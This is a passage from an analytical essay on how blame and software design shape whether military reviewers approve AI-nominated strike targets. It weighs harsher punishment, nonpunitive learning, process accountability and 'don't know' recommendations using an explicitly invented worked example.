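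A researcher with the military's approval times might be able to tell whether reviewers became more careful after the World Central Kitchen dismissals or less careful after Haliva resigned, although the two events were only 17 days apart, so their effects would be hard to separate. It would be easier to compare officers from the Gaza Division and Unit 8200, who bore the most responsibility for the failures of 7 October, with officers elsewhere who worked under the same orders and quotas. Zamir has set aside 2027 for investigating the war as a whole, so Israeli investigators could make that comparison then.

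## Proposals to change who is blamed and for what

Human rights groups want more punishment after wrongful strikes, while Defense Secretary Hegseth has promised troops less punishment in general. Other proposals would keep the penalties as they are and change the investigations or the software.

The worked example of a reviewer deciding whether to approve a machine's logged nomination can show roughly how far each proposal would move the approval threshold. Its numbers are invented, so the order of the rows is more informative than the exact figures.

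| Change | Approval threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Nobody faces punishment for a wrongful strike | 0.52 |
| Every wrongful strike traced to the reviewer brings the severest sanction | 0.68 |
| The system makes no recommendation on the target | 0.73 |
| Investigators find fault as rarely after a missed threat as after a wrongful strike | 0.74 |
| Nobody faces punishment for either error | 0.80 |

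Even very harsh punishment of wrongful strikes raises the threshold less than the changes that make it safer to reject a target, because investigators in the example trace only one wrongful strike in five to the reviewer.

### Punishing wrongful strikes more often

After the Pentagon decided to punish no one for the Kabul drone strike, Human Rights Watch urged Congress to consider reforming the military justice system. The group also wanted a review of 20 years of practices that had killed or injured civilians, not only of the incidents that made the news. Its Washington director, Sarah Holewinski, called the decision a "message of impunity and secrecy".

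The legal scholars Hathaway and Khan argue that a reckless mistake can be a war crime. If they are right, prosecutors could use their argument to bring some cases that now look hopeless to trial.

More prosecutions and reprimands would make a wrongful strike more likely to count as a fault, so reviewers would probably approve fewer doubtful targets. There is little direct evidence for this, and the best is probably the CIA's caution about targeting bin Laden after the Belgrade embassy bombing. But officials were reacting to public criticism in that case, since the dismissal and reprimands came almost a year later.

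In the worked example, expected blame for a wrongful strike would have to be 54 out of 100 to bring the threshold back to 0.80. Courts could not achieve that while most wrongful strikes remain undiscovered or untraced. Anyone who wants punishment to deter bad approvals therefore needs better investigations first.

Harsher punishment could make wrongful strikes harder to investigate, because the military learns of most credible cases from its own people. Suppose investigators find fault three times as often, but frightened crews report half as many strikes. Expected blame would rise by only half, and the military would lose half the reports it could learn from.

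One proposal is to punish people more severely for hiding an error than for making it. American civil aviation has a version of this, a reporting program run by NASA. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. But the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, so it mainly helps with mistakes that did no great harm. A military version would have to cover fatal strikes, and the relatives of the dead would find that leniency much harder to accept.

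Punishment may also fall on the wrong people. Mattis thought this had happened after the ambush in Niger, and it could easily happen to an analyst who misread a video because a general wanted hundreds of targets a day. The military can discipline a general along with a gunship crew, as it did in the Kunduz case, but demanding more punishment does not ensure that it will.

The fear that troops would hesitate under attack is reasonable when a captain faces an approaching aircraft. It is less convincing when planners listed a building as a target weeks earlier, because a pause then does little harm and may be what the reviewer should choose. The military could keep a lenient standard for self-defense and apply a stricter one to planned strikes. People would still argue about cases like the Kabul strike, which fell between the two.

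A different proposal would make the state pay instead of the soldier. The law professor Rebecca Crootof argues in *War Torts* (2022) that states should be liable for the civilian harm they cause in war, even if nobody broke the law. This would avoid scapegoats and most disputes about fault. But it would affect a reviewer only through superiors who objected to the cost, and past payments have been small. After the Kunduz attack, the United States offered $6,000 to the families of the dead, according to ProPublica's *The US Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026).

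### Finding causes instead of culprits

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser who has analyzed thousands of strikes, doubts that punishing the people who carried them out would solve the problem. In a December 2021 PBS report by Schifrin and Rogin, he called the Kabul strike negligent but said the people who should answer for it were "not necessarily the trigger pullers", and pointed to the senior leaders who had overseen flawed procedures.

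Lewis gave the example of a 2010 strike in Afghanistan. Special forces on the ground knew enemy fighters were in a certain direction. The Americans searched along that line with a drone, found three vehicles and followed them. An airstrike then killed dozens of civilians.

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded several officers over that strike. Including Belgrade and Kunduz, three of the eight famous wrongful strikes therefore led to discipline, compared with five of eight missed threats. This makes the gap even weaker evidence than it was before. The same kind of mistake led to the Kabul strike eleven years later, which fits Lewis's view that reprimands don't correct the underlying problem, though nobody knows how many other bad strikes the reprimands may have prevented.

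RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), a commentary by two researchers who had reviewed the Pentagon's procedures for Congress, explains how the military lost track of its lessons. Each command kept its own spreadsheets. After a change of software, one official had to fly to another country to watch the video of a strike. Assessments could establish what had happened but not why, and the Pentagon had nobody assigned to look for patterns across them.

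The commentary recommends the Air Force's safety investigations as a model, because they are nonpunitive and crews get the results as they prepare for their next missions. The comparison is useful, but after a serious crash the Air Force usually also conducts a separate accident investigation, which commanders can use for discipline. Safety investigators can promise confidentiality partly because someone else investigates blame. If the military copied only the safety investigation, a crew that bombed the wrong house would get more protection than a crew that crashed its plane.

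Pilots also have a personal interest in the findings, since the next crash could kill them. A reviewer in an operations center does not run that risk, so the military would have to motivate reviewers in some other way. Lewis thinks that commanders can do this. He had followed the special operations unit behind Talon Anvil for years, and saw it take great care when its leaders stressed protecting civilians and much less when they didn't, as in Syria.

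Learning can reduce wrongful strikes without changing anyone's threshold. If reviewers know that children are often just outside the frame of a drone's camera, they will better estimate the risk of a strike. But a policy that stops punishing only wrongful strikes doesn't correct unequal blame. Reviewers already expect very little blame for those strikes, so the threshold in the example falls only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.52. The military would have to be equally forgiving when someone wrongly rejects a target to correct the imbalance.

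Leniency also does not guarantee that commanders will look for causes. The heads of Central Command and Special Operations Command recommended no discipline for the Kabul strike, and both told PBS that they saw no structural problem either.

### The 2022 action plan and its dismantling

Defense Secretary Austin, their superior, disagreed about the system. In August 2022 he released the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which closely followed the idea of learning from mistakes. The DoD Inspector General (2026) counts 11 objectives and 133 actions in the plan, all due by the end of September 2025.

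Under the plan, the Pentagon placed civilian-harm specialists in its commands and opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and research. The Army revived a school for red teams, which look for mistakes in a plan by arguing against it. The Joint Special Operations Command developed training on cognitive bias and required it before deployments. The Army also began building a shared database of civilian harm reports.

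The plan contained little on individual accountability. It created no new standard of fault or penalty for a wrongful strike, and left discipline to commanders and the existing military justice system. It could still have increased expected blame, because good records make wrongful strikes easier to discover and the evidence harder to lose.

Nobody can say how well the plan worked. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon set measures of success, but the Pentagon did not agree. Official counts of civilians killed fell from nearly 500 in 2017 to one in 2023 and two in 2024, then rose to 153 in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). These counts mostly reflect how much the United States was bombing, so they are poor evidence about the plan.

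The plan also had problems before anyone cut it. Fourteen parts of the department told the inspector general that they struggled to hire qualified people. The steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, and some assignments were as vague as "combatant commands". Still, by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives.

That month the Army's leadership proposed abolishing the plan, the center and the policy behind them. Hegseth polled his top commanders on three options, the mildest of which was to cut 65% of the staff. Nine commanders chose that option and two refused all three, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

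Hegseth made deeper cuts than any commander had chosen to make. The program had shrunk from nearly 200 people to around two dozen by the start of the war with Iran. The Army stopped funding the database a few months before its planned launch. The inspector general concluded that the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives.

Some critics of the program thought that extra oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who need to act quickly. Some kinds of oversight may do that. But the commanders, who would have felt any such effect, wanted to keep the specialists, and Central Command said that the specialists made its forces "more lethal". The poll is decent evidence against this objection, though it doesn't show whether more punishment would make troops hesitate.

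The cuts probably also made wrongful strikes harder to discover. At a Senate hearing, Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his staff had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Five days later he told the House that he and his team had spent the weekend reviewing them and that only the Minab school matched an American strike. An employee of the Center for Civilians in Conflict describes both hearings in Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* and objects that a weekend review falls short of the Pentagon's own procedures. The objection seems fair, since a weekend is not much time to review nearly 40 reports, even for a full staff.

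The Pentagon has tried to make up for some of the lost civilian protection staff with software. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. A defense official called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. Maven recommended the Minab school as a target, so the claim is strange unless the official meant the checks that Palantir added afterward.

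Members of Congress have objected that federal law requires both the center and a civilian casualty policy. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) describes a May 2026 hearing at which Representative Adam Smith told Army Secretary Dan Driscoll that he was violating the law. Driscoll said the Army remained committed to reducing civilian harm and suggested that some of the disruption came from restructuring.

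The Pentagon may reverse part of the cuts. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, its under secretary for policy, proposed a program with 70 full-time staff to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. ProPublica reported in August that the program could soon return in this form. Colby had also told the inspector general that the department would finish reviewing its policy by the end of the year. Like the original plan, his proposal would mainly affect discovery and leave punishment to commanders.

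### Judging the decision rather than the result

A reviewer might reject a warehouse as a target because the newest image of it is 14 months old, and a rocket from the warehouse might later kill three soldiers. The reviewer would have been wrong about the warehouse but may have had a good reason for rejecting it. Under process accountability, investigators would examine that reason and ask whether the reviewer had requested a newer image.

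Courts have applied this idea to military decisions. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg cleared the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the destruction of homes and other property across much of northern Norway during a retreat. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him, but the tribunal judged him by the situation as it had appeared to him at the time. Although Rendulic had overestimated a threat, investigators could apply the same rule to a reviewer who underestimated one.

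In the worked example, this would reduce the chance that investigators find fault with a wrong rejection. If they found fault as rarely as they do after a wrongful strike, the threshold would rise from 0.53 to 0.74.

In a 1999 review of psychological research on this kind of accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision, and when they don't know what that audience wants to hear. If they do know, they tend to move toward that view. A reviewer whose commander complains about short target lists knows what the commander wants to hear, so having to explain each decision to that commander could make the reviewer's decisions worse. Explaining them to somebody outside the command would probably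 work better.

In one experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) found that people who expected to be judged on how they made their decisions were less likely to put more money into a failing product than people who expected to be judged on the results. This gives some hope that a strike cell judged on how it decides might be more willing to drop a mistaken suspicion after hours of watching a car.

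A later study is less favorable to judging people by their methods. Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Forecasters who answered for their methods were better at sharing what they knew, and combining the two kinds of accountability had some of the advantages of each.

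The forecasters in the tournament could eventually compare every prediction with what happened, but many of target reviewers' errors never come to light. If reviewers answered only for known outcomes, they would be judged on a few unusual cases, most of them attacks on their own side. Process accountability is therefore a better choice for reviewers than the tournament results suggest.

Its weakness is that people can follow a procedure without thinking, as Khan's criticism of the air campaign in Iraq and Syria suggests. Reviewers could learn to use a stock sentence about old imagery to reject targets.

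Investigators also find it hard to ignore how a decision turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) found that students rated the same medical decision as better when the patient survived. A military could reduce this bias by giving an outside panel a random sample of files, with approvals and rejections mixed together and the outcomes removed. The panel would sometimes criticize a sloppy approval even though the strike had hit a real rocket store. It would also examine bad rejections that nobody else would notice, so reviewers could not escape scrutiny by rejecting strikes.

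### Changing what the software recommends and records

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that an algorithm return "don't know" instead of a recommendation when it is least certain. The reviewer then has no advice to overrule and can use private information freely. The reviewer also learns that the case is a close one.

A designer who can't add a third answer can instead raise the threshold for the recommendation that people are afraid to override. If judges are afraid to release someone whom the algorithm has marked for jail, the algorithm should recommend jail only in clearer cases. A targeting system would likewise nominate fewer targets.

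Suppose a system shows the reviewer in the worked example the 1,000 evenly spread targets but recommends a strike only on those with a probability above 0.75. Without a recommendation, the reviewer goes back to a threshold of 0.73. Wrongful strikes would fall from about 113 to 36, but the reviewer would reject 266 real threats instead of 138.

McLaughlin and Spiess support their proposal with a model and a simple example, not with data from real judges or doctors. They acknowledge that withholding a risk score destroys useful information. In targeting, a site that the software does not nominate may also never reach a reviewer, so the system would have to display doubtful sites with a neutral label rather than leave them out.

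Commanders could also undo the change by lowering the score at which the system makes a recommendation. The Israeli officer described doing much the same thing by attacking at lower scores when names ran short. The change also works only if the software detects its own uncertainty, and an outdated record like the one at Minab may not trigger a "don't know" answer.

A simpler reform is to make reviewers record their reasons for approvals as well as rejections, so that rejecting a target is no longer the only choice that takes extra work. In the earlier example, the extra work for rejections lowered the threshold to 0.60, and requiring equal work for approvals brings it back to 0.80.

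Better records of approvals would also make wrongful strikes easier to trace. But at the pace of the Iran campaign, reviewers might write "nominated by the system" in every file. A form that required the date of the newest image and the strongest evidence against the target would be harder to fill in without thinking.

A recent Pentagon order on a different subject does the opposite. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 meant to get drone defenses to troops faster. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay.

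The rule makes sense for this equipment because the unit at Port Shuaiba had tried and failed to get such a system, and an unnecessary approval mostly wastes money. If the Pentagon applied the same rule to target nominations, every rejection would require a signature and an explanation but approvals would not, even though a wrong approval could kill a family.

### Making punishment rarer

Hegseth thinks that rules and the fear of investigation hold troops back. In his 2024 book *The War on Warriors*, he recalls a military lawyer in Iraq explaining when soldiers could shoot a man carrying a rocket launcher, and says he told his platoon to ignore the advice. On 30 September 2025 he promised generals and admirals "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". He also told them that honest mistakes should not define a career, and that officers who want a spotless record avoid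 risks.

He signed a set of directives the same day. One changed how inspectors general handle complaints, and he told the officers that anonymous complaints would end. Another concerned how long adverse information stays in personnel files, so that a minor or forgivable mistake would not follow someone forever. He presented these changes mainly as a response to complaints about discrimination and leadership, and did not explain how they would apply to an officer who bombed the wrong building or missed an attack.

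The two parts of Hegseth's program, forgiving honest mistakes and loosening the rules of engagement, could have opposite effects on reviewers. If the military forgives honest mistakes that lead to either missed threats or wrongful strikes, a reviewer has less to fear from rejecting a doubtful target, and the threshold in the worked example rises to 0.80. Looser rules of engagement would lower the threshold, because fewer civilian deaths would count as errors. Hegseth also fired the top military lawyers in February 2025. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told ProPublica that the administration had lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force and broadened the categories of targets.

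Fear of punishment for wrongful strikes probably wasn't holding many reviewers back. So few people had been punished for them that further leniency could hardly reduce the risk. Troops may still overestimate their risk of punishment, but a commander could correct that by telling them how rarely strikes lead to discipline.

The new rules on complaints may affect blame for missed threats more than blame for wrongful strikes, because soldiers use inspectors general and foreign civilians in practice can't. If fewer soldiers complain, fewer commanders will face blame for leaving troops exposed. This could narrow the gap in blame between the two errors, but only by making failures to protect troops harder to discover.

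Hegseth's department has so far not publicly punished anyone for Minab or Port Shuaiba, so it appears to be lenient about both errors. He has been less forgiving about the withdrawal from Afghanistan. When he ordered another review of it, he cited the Americans killed at Abbey Gate and promised accountability.
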